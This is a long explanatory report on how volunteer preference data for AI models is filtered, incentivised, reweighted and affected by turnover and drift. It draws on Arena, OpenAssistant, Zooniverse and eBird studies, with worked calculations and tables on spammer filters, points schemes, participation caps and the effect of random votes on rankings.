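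Arena's early test for suspicious users could also flag careful users with unusual tastes, because it compares each user's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. Chiang and colleagues tried the test on 25 users who had behaved oddly, for example by typing "hi" 100 times, and 25 ordinary ones. The stricter setting flagged 13 of the odd users and one of the ordinary ones. But a random sample of 25 ordinary users may not include any careful users with unusual tastes.

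*Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) compares common methods of removing spammers from labels on subjective questions. Many of the methods were about equally good at identifying spammers, but some removed far more honest people who disagreed with the majority. With most methods, removing more people reduced the variety of opinions without catching spammers any more accurately. The methods were much better at finding people who clicked at random than people who always gave the same answer. Spammers often answered less randomly than honest annotators, so a filter that looks for erratic answers can remove honest people instead of spammers.

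*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends deciding what disagreement means for a task before choosing how to handle it. Organisers should correct lapses and unclear instructions, but record and study any disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experiences.

Most tasks involve both real disagreement and error, and asking people to judge the same pair again can help separate them. Swapping the answers' positions the second time also exposes anyone who always clicks the left one. Suppose a project repeats five pairs and allows one mismatch. SciArena's researchers repeated 94% of their choices, and about 97% of people that consistent would pass, as would 19% of people who tossed a coin.

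This check gives volunteers extra work and still misses some problems. A person who always picks the longer answer without reading either will pass, and so will someone who sincerely believes a false claim. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators labelled how one sentence relates to another, explained their labels, and later judged whether their own and other people's explanations made sense. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after annotators rejected their own mistakes, and to 0.69 after their peers rejected more. For 92 of the 153 "neutral" labels that failed the checks, peers objected but the original annotators did not. The annotators may have missed their own errors, or the peers may have outvoted a legitimate reading.

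Gold items can help if they test only things that nobody reasonably disputes, such as whether an answer is on topic. Someone who prefers brief answers can pass these tests as easily as anyone else. Another option is to compare people with others in their own group, as *NUTMEG* does, although this doesn't protect someone whose views are unusual within the group.

The safest policy is to remove people for failing such gold items or repeatedly contradicting themselves, not for disagreeing with the crowd. This will leave some careless voters in the data, but their random errors tend to cancel out, whereas later analysis cannot recover the views of people the filter removes.

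The methods need different kinds of data, and some of them are out of reach for a project with brief, anonymous visitors:

| Method | Data needed per person | Data needed per item | What it tolerates | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | One vote | Enough comparisons to link each option to the rest | Random errors | Opposing tastes and shared biases |
| Crowd-BT | About 20 to 40 votes in Chen and colleagues' tests | As for Bradley–Terry | Random clickers and people who misunderstand the task | Honest minorities, or a mostly unreliable crowd without gold items |
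| Bradley–Terry with individual precision | Enough votes to estimate each person's precision | As for Bradley–Terry | People who are unsure about close pairs | Honest minorities, whose votes count for less |
| Attentiveness from unequal models | About 50 votes in Cai and Li's tests | One vote on answers from two unequal models | Random clickers | Evenly matched models, or users with different tastes |
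| Ranked pairs | One ranking | Several rankings of the same replies | Cycles | Many careless rankers, or uses that depend on the size of a majority |
| Mixture model | Several votes on related questions | Votes from each type of voter | Opposing tastes, even in unknown groups | One or two votes per person |
| Group-specific model | A few votes and the person's group | Votes from every group | Differences between known groups | Small or unknown groups, and differences within a group |
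| Distributional preference learning | One vote, with no record of who cast it | One vote, if there are many similar comparisons | Conflicting standards that nobody recorded | Finding out who disagrees, or whether they were careless |

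## Do points, badges and leaderboards improve the data?

Filtering and weighting deal with poor labels after volunteers submit them. Many projects also try to get better labels from the start by offering points, ranks or leaderboard places. These rewards can steer people towards neglected tasks and probably lead some to do more work, but there is little evidence that they make individual judgements more accurate.

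### OpenAssistant's points

OpenAssistant gave more points for harder tasks and held back many of the points until other volunteers had judged the work. Volunteers earned extra points for a reply if others ranked it highly and did not consider it spam, and could lose points if others marked it as spam or voted it down. Points counted towards daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards, and volunteers rose through levels as they collected more.

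Moderators had a second leaderboard, the "Trollboard", which ranked users by the negative labels, reports and down-votes they had received. Kilcher and colleagues found it effective because it helped a few moderators, who had to watch over thousands of users, decide whom to check first. A high rank did not prove bad faith, since unpopular opinions can also attract down-votes.

Kilcher and colleagues describe the points and leaderboards as one of the main pillars of quality control, but they report no comparison with volunteers who worked without them. They do show that moderation removed some of the worst messages. Deleted messages had an average obscenity score of 1.97% on an automated test, compared with 0.57% for those the project kept. These scores don't show whether the points affected what people wrote.

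Some volunteers broke the rules by pasting in answers from ChatGPT, and the project banned those it caught. Points may have encouraged them, but they might have done it anyway. In the survey of contributors, 62% said the tasks were enjoyable and 95% were glad to have taken part, but those figures don't show whether points contributed to either result.

The project's guidelines instructed volunteers to keep replies concise, but the page for writing replies had a progress bar to encourage longer ones.

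### Ranks, games and competitions

Citizen science projects have used similar rewards for longer. Old Weather, a project on the website Zooniverse, asked volunteers to transcribe weather observations from old Royal Navy logbooks. Volunteers could rise from cadet to lieutenant. Whoever classified the most pages from a ship's logbooks became its captain (Zooniverse, 2013). According to the project summary *oldWeather1&2*, more than 16,000 people took part and produced around 7 million observations. There was no version without ranks to compare against, so nobody knows how much of this work was due to the ranks.

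The captain's rank rewarded the number of pages transcribed, not their accuracy. Reeves, West and Simperl (2018), in *A Game Without Competition is Hardly a Game*, cite a 2013 study by Eveleigh and colleagues as finding that competition can become stressful and demotivating once one player is too far ahead to catch. They describe this and similar studies as mainly surveys of volunteers' experiences. Such surveys can help explain why people leave, but they can't show whether their transcriptions were right.

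Other volunteers liked the ranks. In *Promotion/Level-Up System*, a discussion on another Zooniverse project's forum, a user called bjy21 wanted promotions like Old Weather's as a reason to classify more images. An administrator replied that status based on volume can encourage quick, sloppy work and make a project look daunting to newcomers.

In *Gamers, Citizen Scientists, and Data*, Prestopnik, Crowston and Wang measured players' accuracy in two games they built around the same task, answering questions about photographs of moths. In Happy Match, players sorted ten photographs at a time and earned points for their accuracy on two hidden gold items, which are photographs whose correct answers were already known. In Forgotten Island, a science-fiction adventure, players earned in-game money for every photograph they classified and paid a small fine for mistakes on gold items.

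| Measure | Happy Match | Forgotten Island |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.2% | 77.5% |
| Accuracy without players who scored below 60% | 79.9% | 80.5% |
| Players who made at least one classification decision | 92% | 48% |
| Players who made at least 50 decisions | 29% | 18% |
| Contributors who returned on another day | 11% | 28% |

The accuracy figures cover players who made at least 20 decisions. The small gap between the games came from a minority of careless players. About 9% of Forgotten Island's players scored below 60%, compared with 2% of Happy Match's. Some low scorers answered faster and faster until they were no more accurate than chance, usually by clicking the first of seven options. The researchers identified these cheats by looking for players who were both fast and inaccurate, because some experienced players were fast and accurate.

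Retention depends on how it is measured. Half of Forgotten Island's players left before reaching the first classification task, but those who contributed were more likely to come back another day.

Players chose their own game, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a game from the kind of person it attracted. Both games offered rewards, and the study had no plain version of the task to compare them with. The photographs affected accuracy much more than the type of game did. In Happy Match, people who went on to play again were right 80% of the time in their first game with moths but 63% with sharks, perhaps because some of the shark photographs showed only part of the animal.

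In Eyewire, players trace nerve cells through images of a mouse's retina. They earn points for each section they trace and are ranked on daily, weekly and monthly leaderboards. The Eyewire team added competitions after activity fell sharply in the first month or so. Reeves and colleagues interviewed six team members, then used a year of records to compare competition days with other days. They counted players, contributions and chat messages, but didn't test whether competitions make the tracing more accurate.

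The competitions reward different things. In "Team Versus", the team with the most points wins, whereas "Accuracy Happy Hour" requires players to be more than 80% accurate. An organiser who wants careful work has more reason to copy "Accuracy Happy Hour".

### Sending volunteers where they are needed

Points seem to work better when the problem is a gap in the data. eBird collects birdwatchers' sightings, mostly from places near where people live. Its Avicaching game, which began in March 2015 as a pilot in two counties in New York State, offered extra points for visiting neglected sites.

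Xue, Davies and colleagues, in *Behavior Identification in Two-stage Games for Incentivizing Citizen Science Exploration*, describe how the organisers set the rewards. They used past records to estimate where each birdwatcher would normally go, then predicted how extra points would change those visits, allowing for travel distance and the birds at each site. A computer then searched for the set of rewards that would spread the visits most evenly.

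One of their measures of unevenness is the average gap between each site's share of the visits and an equal share. Suppose one of four sites gets 70% of the visits and the others get 10% each. An equal share is 25%, so the gaps are 45, 15, 15 and 15 percentage points, or 22.5 on average. If awarding points changes the shares to 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%, the average gap falls to 7.5.

Xue and colleagues report that the rewards were "remarkably effective" at moving effort to under-sampled areas, and that the new data improved models of where species live. The new sightings could improve the models without being more accurate, because they came from places the organisers knew little about. Diekert, Munzinger and colleagues (2023), in *Explicit incentives increase citizen science recordings*, found that incentives increased the number of recordings.

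A preference project could use the same idea to fill gaps in its languages or subjects. English and Spanish dominated OpenAssistant's data, and extra points for other languages might have helped. But the points would also have encouraged people to judge answers in languages they barely knew, so the project would have needed to check fluency first.

### Telling volunteers why the work matters

Organisers can also try to motivate people without points. *Research as Leisure*, a working draft by Lyons and Zhang (2018), describes a randomised experiment on Zooniverse that tested two messages. Three groups of about 10,000 regular contributors each received an email asking them to classify photographs of Kenyan rangeland. One group read that their work would advance crowd science and machine learning. Another read that it would save the researchers time and the need to hire student assistants. A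 control group read neither.

| Message | Classifications per contributor | All questions about an image answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 18.6 | 45.5% |
| Value of the results | 11.8 | 55.0% |
| Value of the volunteers' labour | 8.3 | 46.5% |

People who saw either message made fewer classifications on average. Lyons and Zhang write in their public summary that both messages also raised quality, but in the draft's figures only the message about results clearly did. The people who saw that message did less work, but Lyons and Zhang's adjusted count of fully correct classifications per person was about the same for them (6.5) as for the control group (6.6).

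The message may have made people more careful or attracted people who were better at the task. Lyons and Zhang favour the second explanation. The experiment randomised who received each email, but only 197 people contributed, and they chose to do so after reading it. The margins of error for accuracy also appear to treat every classification as independent, although many came from the same people, so the 9.5-point improvement is less certain than it looks.

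### What people do to earn points

A reward for each completed item favours speed. Suppose a careful judgement takes a minute and is right 90% of the time, while a hasty one takes 15 seconds and is right 60% of the time. At one point per item, a careful volunteer earns 60 points an hour and a hasty one earns 240. If a right answer earns a point and a wrong one loses a point, both earn 48 points an hour. If a wrong answer loses two points, the careful volunteer earns 42 and the hasty one loses 48.

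Organisers can apply such penalties only where they know the right answer, so they need hidden gold items. The penalties also have to be large enough to deter rushing. Forgotten Island used both gold items and penalties, but some players still rushed.

Where there is no right answer, an obvious alternative is to reward people for agreeing with the majority. Suppose a volunteer earns 10 points for matching the majority of the other voters and nothing otherwise. If q is the chance that the majority shares the volunteer's honest opinion, then an honest vote earns 10q points on average and the opposite vote earns 10(1 − q). The gain from misreporting is therefore

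10 × (1 − 2q)

| Chance that the majority agrees with the volunteer | Honest vote earns | Opposite vote earns | Gain from misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 7 | 3 | −4 |
| 50% | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 30% | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 10% | 1 | 9 | 8 |

Anyone who thinks they are probably in the minority earns more by voting against their own opinion. Taking points away for disagreement makes this worse. With a five-point penalty, someone whose opinion has a 30% chance of matching gains 6 points instead of 4 by voting the other way. Many volunteers will care more about being honest than about a few points, but the pressure falls entirely on people with minority views, including anyone who notices a false claim that most voters will miss.

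This kind of reward does less harm when people don't know what the crowd thinks. Suppose volunteers know that opinion is split 60–40 but have no idea which side is larger. Each volunteer has a 60% chance of being in the majority, so an honest vote is more likely to earn points than a dishonest one. But if the project shows people their points after each vote, they will soon learn what the majority likes.

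The resulting data can look excellent. In the previous section's example, 60% of voters prefer detailed answers and 40% prefer brief ones, so two random voters agree 52% of the time. If everyone in the minority starts voting for detailed answers to earn points, agreement rises to 100%, although nobody's taste has changed. None of the aggregation models in the previous section could recover the minority's preferences from these votes. OpenAssistant's deferred points put a milder form of this pressure on people who write replies, because they earn more by writing what the rankers like.

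On an all-time leaderboard, a newcomer may be thousands of points behind and have no hope of catching up. Leaderboards that reset every day or week, like those in OpenAssistant and Eyewire, give new people a better chance, but they still reward volume if points are awarded for volume.

Rewards may also weaken the interest that brought volunteers to a project. Reeves and colleagues cite research in which this happened to some volunteers, while points and competitions suited other people's motives. Prestopnik and colleagues argue that badges and scores mean little to people who don't already value the work, and that those who do may not need them. In their moth version of Happy Match, players who were more interested in science were slightly more accurate (a correlation of 0.19), but interest in games made no clear difference. Attracting more gamers therefore might not produce better labels.

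### Reward schemes for AI feedback

Two recent schemes try to reward the quality of people's feedback on AI models. *Crowd-SFT*, by Sotiropoulos, Thottungal Valapu and colleagues (2025), divides users into groups, each of which trains its own copy of a model. The copy closest to a target chosen by an expert advances to the next round. With three groups, members of the best group earn three points each, members of the second earn two, and members of the third earn one.

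The researchers tested whether these points were fair by comparing them with Shapley values, which measure a person's contribution by averaging how much they add to every possible group of other people. The two were correlated, but the correlation weakened as the number of users rose from 10 to 100. Grouping users at random generally gave fairer points than a method that increasingly put high scorers together.

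All of this took place in a simulation using records of people's film preferences. It assumed everyone was honest, so it provides no evidence about how points would affect real people's effort. A careless member of a good group would earn as much as a careful one. The "expert" target was the taste of one randomly chosen user, so the scheme rewarded groups for moving the model towards that person's preferences. This is reasonable if the expert knows the right answer, but on a matter of taste it would penalise people for having different preferences.

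Yupp opened to the public in June 2025 and gave people free access to more than 500 AI models, according to the website Infinity Compliance. Users spent credits to ask questions and earned credits by rating the answers. The start-up newsletter Failory reports that better feedback earned more credits and that some users could later exchange credits for money. Those users were no longer volunteers in the usual sense.

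A credit scheme like Yupp's gives people a reason to rate answers even when they have no real preference, because they need credits for their next question. Giving more credits for better feedback could counter this, but only if the company can recognise better feedback. If it checks ratings against other users' choices, users again have an incentive to guess what the majority chose. There seems to be no published test of whether Yupp's ratings were more accurate than ratings given without credits.

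Yupp announced its closure on 31 March 2026. It had attracted more than 1.3 million users and some paying AI laboratories, but the company said it had not found a strong enough market, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果*, 2026). The number of users shows that credits can attract a large crowd, but the closure is not evidence that the ratings were bad, since a business can fail for many reasons.

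## What do dropout and turnover do to the data?

Points and prizes can attract volunteers, but most people soon stop contributing. In *Crowd science user contribution patterns and their implications*, Sauermann and Franzoni (2015) measured how quickly volunteers stopped contributing to the seven projects that Zooniverse launched in 2010, which included Old Weather and Planet Hunters. They used daily records of every volunteer's work during each project's first 180 days.

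### Most people come once

The seven projects had 100,386 participants, who worked 129,540 hours without pay. On average, 73% of a project's participants took part on only one day, and they supplied 15% of the classifications. The most active 10% supplied 79% (71% to 88% across the projects).

Heavy contributors contributed so much mainly because they kept coming back, though their visits became less frequent over time. About 4% of participants were active on seven or more days. The average gap between their visits grew from five days at the start to eight days by the seventh visit.

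Little had changed nearly a decade later. Strasser, Tancoigne and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying online citizen science*, found that in November 2019 the most active 10% of volunteers did 79% of the work on Galaxy Zoo, Zooniverse's galaxy-sorting project, while the less active half did under 3%. Of the 2.3 million accounts that had ever contributed to Zooniverse, 0.9% were active in June 2021. On eBird, 49% were, perhaps because birdwatchers go out looking for birds anyway.

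Work on the seven projects peaked at launch, when Zooniverse announced them to its existing members, and then declined. Emails, social media and press coverage produced brief spikes. One spike, about 120 days in, coincided with a *Time* magazine article about Planet Hunters. New volunteers kept arriving, but they did not make up for the work lost when earlier ones left.

The top 10% also took 14% less time per classification on average. They were typically no faster than other volunteers on their first day and gained the advantage over later visits, so Sauermann and Franzoni attribute it to practice. The study measured speed but not accuracy, so its data can't show whether regular volunteers also made fewer mistakes.

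### Why image projects can tolerate dropout

A label on a photograph is complete as soon as the volunteer clicks, so someone who leaves after three photographs has supplied three usable labels, and the site shows the next photograph to somebody else. If the site assigns photographs at random, dropout slows the project but doesn't leave any particular kind of photograph unlabelled.

Sauermann and Franzoni conclude that crowds suit work that divides into small, independent tasks and has no tight deadline. They are less suited to work that needs the same people for months. OpenAssistant used single-step tasks for the same reason.

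Arena's tasks are short too, but its visitors write their own prompts. If a group of programmers stops visiting, Arena also loses their coding questions. Turnover therefore changes which questions people judge as well as who judges them.

Dropout also makes it hard to estimate a volunteer's skill. If one item in ten is a gold item, a volunteer who labels five items has a 59% chance of seeing no gold items. Even one or two would be too few to measure the volunteer's accuracy. In the herbarium study, more than half of the online volunteers scored five images or fewer.

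A project can treat volunteers who have come only once as average until it knows more about them. This does little harm on Zooniverse, where they supply a small part of the data. Arena depends on them far more. In the votes analysed in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, the most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes, and the other 99% averaged two or three votes each.

Turnover can change the quality of the data even if no individual gets better or worse. Suppose regular volunteers are right 96% of the time and first-time visitors 82%, the figures for the most and least active groups in the herbarium study. If regulars supply 80% of the labels, overall accuracy is 93%. If a newspaper article brings in many first-time visitors and the regulars' share falls to 40%, accuracy falls to 88%. A project that compares data from different months should check how much of each month's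 work came from first-time visitors.

### How many people does a crowd amount to?

When a few people do most of the work, the number of contributors gives a misleading idea of how many opinions the data contain. A better measure is the effective number of contributors. If w is the number of labels that each person supplied, it is

effective number = (Σw)² / Σw²

where Σ means "add up over everybody". The formula comes from asking how far individual tastes could push the combined result. Suppose each person's taste differs from the crowd's average by a fixed amount, and these differences have a variance of τ². Combining all the labels gives each person influence in proportion to their share of the work, so individual tastes add a variance of τ² × Σw² / (Σw)² to the result. If N people had all done equal amounts, the added variance would be τ²/N. Setting the two equal and solving for N gives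 the effective number.

Suppose 1,000 people supply 9,000 labels. One hundred people supply 72 each, or 80% of the total, and the other 900 supply two each. The effective number of contributors is 9,000² / (100 × 72² + 900 × 2²), or about 155. For questions on which tastes differ, the 1,000 people are equivalent to about 155 people who each supplied the same number of labels.

Even a big reduction in the effective number of contributors may not matter much for a large project. The Arena votes in the drift study came from 398,059 voters, and the share cast by the top 1% implies an effective number below 90,000, which is still very large. Small groups within a project are a bigger worry. If 20 people contribute in some language and one of them does half the work, their effective number is below four. A reward model trained on their labels would heavily reflect that one person's preferences.

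### Caps and weights

The simplest remedy is to cap how many labels the project uses from each person. Chen and colleagues, for example, capped each annotator at 40 comparisons. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) lists a limit on votes from each IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) among Arena's security measures. The project can instead keep every label but give each person the same total weight. If one volunteer gives 72 labels and another gives two, each of the first volunteer's labels then counts one thirty-sixth as much as each of the second's.

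Both remedies reduce precision in one way and can improve it in another. The table applies them to the imaginary crowd of 1,000 and shows the margin of error for a question that splits opinion about evenly. In one column, people differ only by random error, while in the other, each person has a slight lasting preference, so two votes by the same person match 55% of the time instead of 50% (a correlation of 0.1).

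| Rule | Labels used | Effective contributors | Margin, random error only | Margin, slight lasting preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 9,000 | 155 | ±1.0 points | ±2.7 points |
| At most 20 labels each | 3,800 | 331 | ±1.6 points | ±2.3 points |
| At most 10 labels each | 2,800 | 576 | ±1.9 points | ±2.2 points |
| At most 2 labels each | 2,000 | 1,000 | ±2.2 points | ±2.3 points |
| All labels, equal weight per person | 9,000 | 1,000 | ±2.1 points | ±2.2 points |

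If people differ only by random error, capping the number of labels per person wastes good data. But if they have even slight lasting preferences, the project can discard two-thirds of its labels and get a more precise answer, because one person's seventy-second label adds very little.

Heavy contributors may also want different things from everyone else, in which case the main problem is bias. Suppose the hundred busiest people choose the more detailed answer 70% of the time and the other 900 choose it 50% of the time. The average person chooses it 52% of the time, but 66% of the labels are for it if there is no cap. Collecting ten times as many labels in the same proportions would still give 66%. A cap of ten labels per person would lower the figure to 57%, and weighting each person equally would lower it to 52%.

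Caps and equal weights do more harm on questions with a right answer, because the busiest volunteers are often the most accurate. A cap of ten in the herbarium study would have discarded most of the work by the people who were right 96% of the time. It makes sense to limit each person's influence on questions of taste and to keep all of an accurate volunteer's work on questions of fact, but a vote on two chatbot answers often involves both.

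Some projects encourage their most active volunteers to contribute a larger share of the data. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) describes a community arena for Basque that collected 12,890 preferences from about 1,680 people in 14 days. The organisers offered prizes based on activity to get more people and votes. Such prizes may well attract people, but they also give the keenest volunteers a reason to vote more often.

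### Who stays?

The people who remain are rarely a cross-section of the public. Using first names in usernames, Strasser and colleagues estimated that 68% of Galaxy Zoo's volunteers were male, while those on eBird and the nature-recording site iNaturalist were close to evenly split by gender. In earlier surveys of Zooniverse volunteers, more than 70% had a bachelor's degree. On Foldit, a protein-folding game, 80% of the players whose profiles mentioned an occupation worked in science or computing.

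OpenAssistant's volunteers seem to have been even less varied, at least in gender. In the survey described earlier, 89.1% of respondents identified as male, and the median age was 26. The survey reached only about 2% of the volunteers and probably over-represented the most active.

Publicity also affects who joins. Kilcher and colleagues attribute the large amount of Spanish in OpenAssistant's data to promotion by well-known figures in Spanish-language machine learning. They warn that the values and interests of a few very active people are probably over-represented, and call for research on how much this matters.

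Evidence from paid participants suggests that the ages of the people in a crowd could matter a good deal. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to talk to two unnamed models side by side and choose the better one. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places out of 28, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model from the French company Mistral came 1st among Americans aged 18 to 34 and 2nd among Britons of that age, but 5th among Americans and 10th among Britons aged 55 or over. The researchers work for Prolific, which recruits paid participants for studies and so benefits if people believe that representative samples matter, but they have published their data for others to check.

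Gender, age and nationality still don't account for most of what people disagree about. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with samples that matched each country's population on age, gender, education and region. Each person chose one of four answers to each of 20 everyday chatbot requests. Some sets of answers contrasted religious and traditional values with secular ones, and others contrasted personal freedom with economic or physical security.

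Preferences varied widely within all five countries. The average person was near the middle on both scales, but every combination of values had substantial support in each country. A project could therefore recruit the right number of Brazilians and still get an unrepresentative set of Brazilian opinions.

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, then built a preference dataset called Community Alignment. They paid 3,603 annotators in the same five countries between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education, and collected 233,319 comparisons. A subset of 2,215 annotators is balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. The median annotator made 67 comparisons and the average was about 65, so no small group can have dominated the dataset as heavy contributors did in OpenAssistant. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where people disagree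 about the same answers.

### What reweighting can and can't repair

If a project knows who its volunteers are, it can give more weight to groups that are too small:

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the sample

Suppose 89.1% of a project's 270 contributors are men, all of them contribute equally, and the organisers want men to have half the influence. To achieve this, they give each man a weight of 0.56 and everyone else a weight of 4.59. About 29 people then have half the influence, and the effective number of contributors falls from 270 to about 105. The results are more representative but less precise, and careless answers from one of those 29 people distort them eight times as much as careless answers from one man.

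The method also assumes that the members of a group who volunteer are like those who don't. A woman who joins an open-source machine-learning project may have more in common with the men there than with most other women, and giving her answers extra weight can't correct for that.

Reweighting can't correct for a group that is absent from the sample, because there are no votes to weight. Suppose people over 65 are a fifth of the population but none of them vote, and 60% of everyone else prefers answer A. The share of the whole population that prefers A could be anywhere from 48% to 68%, depending on what people over 65 think. Organisers could assume that they agree with the oldest group who did vote, but that would be a guess. Petrova and colleagues recruited similar numbers from each of 22 groups, then adjusted their results to match census figures. They covered only two countries, so their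 weights can't represent people anywhere else.

Answers that models don't offer cause a similar problem. When Zhang and colleagues gave their survey's requests to 21 language models, the English replies matched only 41% of people's preferences, because nearly all the replies leaned towards secular values and personal freedom. Of the sets of four replies from the same model, 60–80% contained no traditional answer or no security-minded one, so annotators who would have chosen such an answer could not. For Community Alignment, the researchers told a model to write several replies at once that represented diverse values. In their tests, this raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%.

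Reweighting also requires information that many sites never collect. Arena's votes are anonymous. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) analyses about 136,000 of them from 2025 and notes that the language of the prompt was the only clue to a voter's group. The Basque arena shows that volunteers will tolerate a few questions. Its participants had to register their education and their level of Basque before voting. From these answers, the organisers could see that most participants had a degree and spoke Basque well, and they could give people without degrees more weight or recruit more of them.

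### Voters who became harder to please

Turnover would matter less if people's standards stayed the same. On Arena, the voters, prompts and models all change at once, so it is hard to tell whether the voters' standards have changed. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* addresses this by looking only at models that stayed the same. Some were dated versions that companies had promised not to alter, and others had published weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The researchers found 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of these models between May 2023 and August 2024.

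When each pair was compared with itself at different dates, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share averaged 17.1% over the whole period. Few pairs stayed on the site for long, so this trend combines many overlapping short periods. But 14 pairs had at least 50 votes in each of 2023 and 2024, and the share rose for every one of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

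Voters' choices between the two answers were steadier. From January to August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points, while the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend (0.00 points a month). The data rule out a change in that share of more than about two points in either direction. The stronger model's share fell during 2023, when there were few votes and most of the models were weak. Ties did not change, so the extra "both are bad" votes came from people who would previously have picked a winner.

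A shift toward harder questions seems to explain little of the trend, which was almost the same, at 1.63 points a month, after the researchers adjusted for each prompt's language, subject and difficulty. On easy English prompts, it was 1.30 points a month. The trend also persisted in the periods between changes to Arena's website, and among models whose answers kept the same average length, which makes a hidden change to the models less likely. The vote records did not include the prompts themselves, so the researchers could not compare verdicts on identical questions.

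They also checked whether stricter people had simply replaced lenient ones:

| Comparison | Rise in "both are bad" per month |
|---|---|
| All votes on the same pair of models | 1.71 points |
| Same voter, seen over at least a month | 1.90 points |
| Same voter judging the same pair, over a month apart | 2.30 points |
| Newcomers' first recorded votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 points |
| All votes except those of the most active 1% | 1.65 points |

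Individual voters became stricter over time, so turnover can't be the whole explanation. Newcomers were also already stricter when they cast their first vote, presumably because they had used better chatbots elsewhere. Voters were no harsher right after seeing a strong model, which suggests that standards rose gradually with experience. People may have come to expect more or learned to spot more faults, but the votes can't distinguish between the two.

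None of this was visible in Arena's overall figures. Across all models, "both are bad" made up 19.4% of votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, because rising standards had cancelled out the improvement in the models. A typical model from the end of the period would have been expected to score 78% against a typical one from the start.

The results are mostly reassuring for preference data, because judgments of which answer was better seem to have kept their meaning through 2024. The standard for a good enough answer changed, however, so a developer who combines "acceptable" labels from several years is mixing different standards. Quality ratings like OpenAssistant's could have the same problem, although nobody seems to have tested this.

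### Correcting the drift with frozen models

The drift was similar for nearly all the frozen models, so some of them can serve as a reference for the others. Suppose the share of "both are bad" votes on a model's answers rises from 15% to 22% over four months. If the share also rises by six points for pairs of other models known not to have changed, only one of the seven points needs another explanation.

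The researchers tested this on 18 frozen models with at least 10,000 votes each. Without a correction, the models appeared to get worse by an average of 1.40 points a month, and the decline was significant for 17 of them. The researchers then subtracted each month's change on pairs that did not include the model being tested. The average trend fell to 0.19 points a month, and only three models still appeared to be getting worse.

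To use this method, a site has to keep showing people some old models, which most visitors would probably rather not see. Old models also receive new prompts, so a lasting change in what people ask could still distort the correction. Asking people to judge the same saved answers every few months would be a stricter test. A project also shouldn't always remove the drift. If people now need more from a chatbot, developers want to know the current standard, so the researchers recommend reporting both the corrected and uncorrected figures.

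### When a voter is a network address

The drift study identifies voters by a code that Arena's organisers derived from the IP address. Students who share one university address would be counted as one very active voter, and someone who votes at home and then on a phone would be counted as two people. Pattern Perception, a Zooniverse project about maps, also counted some people more than once. About half of its users had not registered, and its paper, *Citizen science*, explains that the site counted them again when they returned.

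Counting addresses instead of people overstates how concentrated participation is when people share an address, and understates it when one person uses several. A limit on votes per address can stop a whole office from voting while barely affecting someone who moves between networks. Sauermann and Franzoni had more reliable data because volunteers in their seven projects had to create an account, which took only a few seconds.

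These problems also weaken part of the evidence on drift. Some of the "same voters" who became stricter may have been different people sharing a network, and some "newcomers" may have been regular visitors with a new address. The rise on unchanged pairs of models doesn't depend on identifying anybody, so the evidence that Arena's crowd became harder to please is still strong. The evidence that the same individuals became stricter is somewhat weaker.

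## What do bad votes do to rankings and trained models?

Some voters click without reading. If their votes are random, it is easy to calculate the effect on a ranking. Suppose a share r of all votes is random, so that half of them go to each answer, and careful voters prefer model A with probability p. The observed win rate is then

(1 − r) × p + r / 2

If careful voters prefer model A to model B 75% of the time and a fifth of all votes are random, A wins 70% of the time. Arena reports scores on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. On that scale, the random votes cut A's lead from about 191 points to 147.

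| Win rate among careful voters | Lead with no random votes | Lead with 10% random | Lead with 20% random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 35 | 31 | 28 |
| 75% | 191 | 168 | 147 |
| 95% | 512 | 392 | 315 |

Random votes move every win rate towards 50% but, on average, never past it, so the model that careful voters prefer still comes out ahead. Their main effect is to make rankings less precise. If a fraction r of votes are random, the preferred model's margin over 50% is multiplied by 1 − r, while chance variation stays about the same, so separating two close models takes about 1 / (1 − r)² times as many votes. That is 23% more votes if 10% are random and 56% more if 20% are.

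Some careless voting biases the results. A person who always clicks the longer answer adds to a bias that many voters share, whereas one who always clicks the left-hand answer adds only noise, as long as the site places the models at random.

### A simulation with real votes

Zhao, Rush and Goyal tested the effect of random votes on about 55,000 Arena votes covering 64 models. They treated the recorded votes as correct, replaced some of them with random ones and recalculated the ranks of three models:

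| Model | Original rank | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |

With 10% random votes, two of the three models moved five places. This is compatible with the calculation above, which describes the average result, because this dataset is small. Each vote involves two models, so the average model has only about 1,700 votes. Even without random votes, its win rate has a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points, or 16 Elo points. In the middle of a list of 64 models, a shift of that size could easily change a model's rank by several places.

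The results for Llama-2-13b-chat also look like chance, since the model fell two places with 5% random votes and rose five with 10%. Sparse data therefore probably explain much of the movement. The researchers report only one rank for each case, with no repeated trials or margins of error, so it is hard to be more precise. They point out that the three models appear in less than 10% of the votes, but any three of the 64 would appear in about 9% on average, so sparse data are a problem for the whole ranking.

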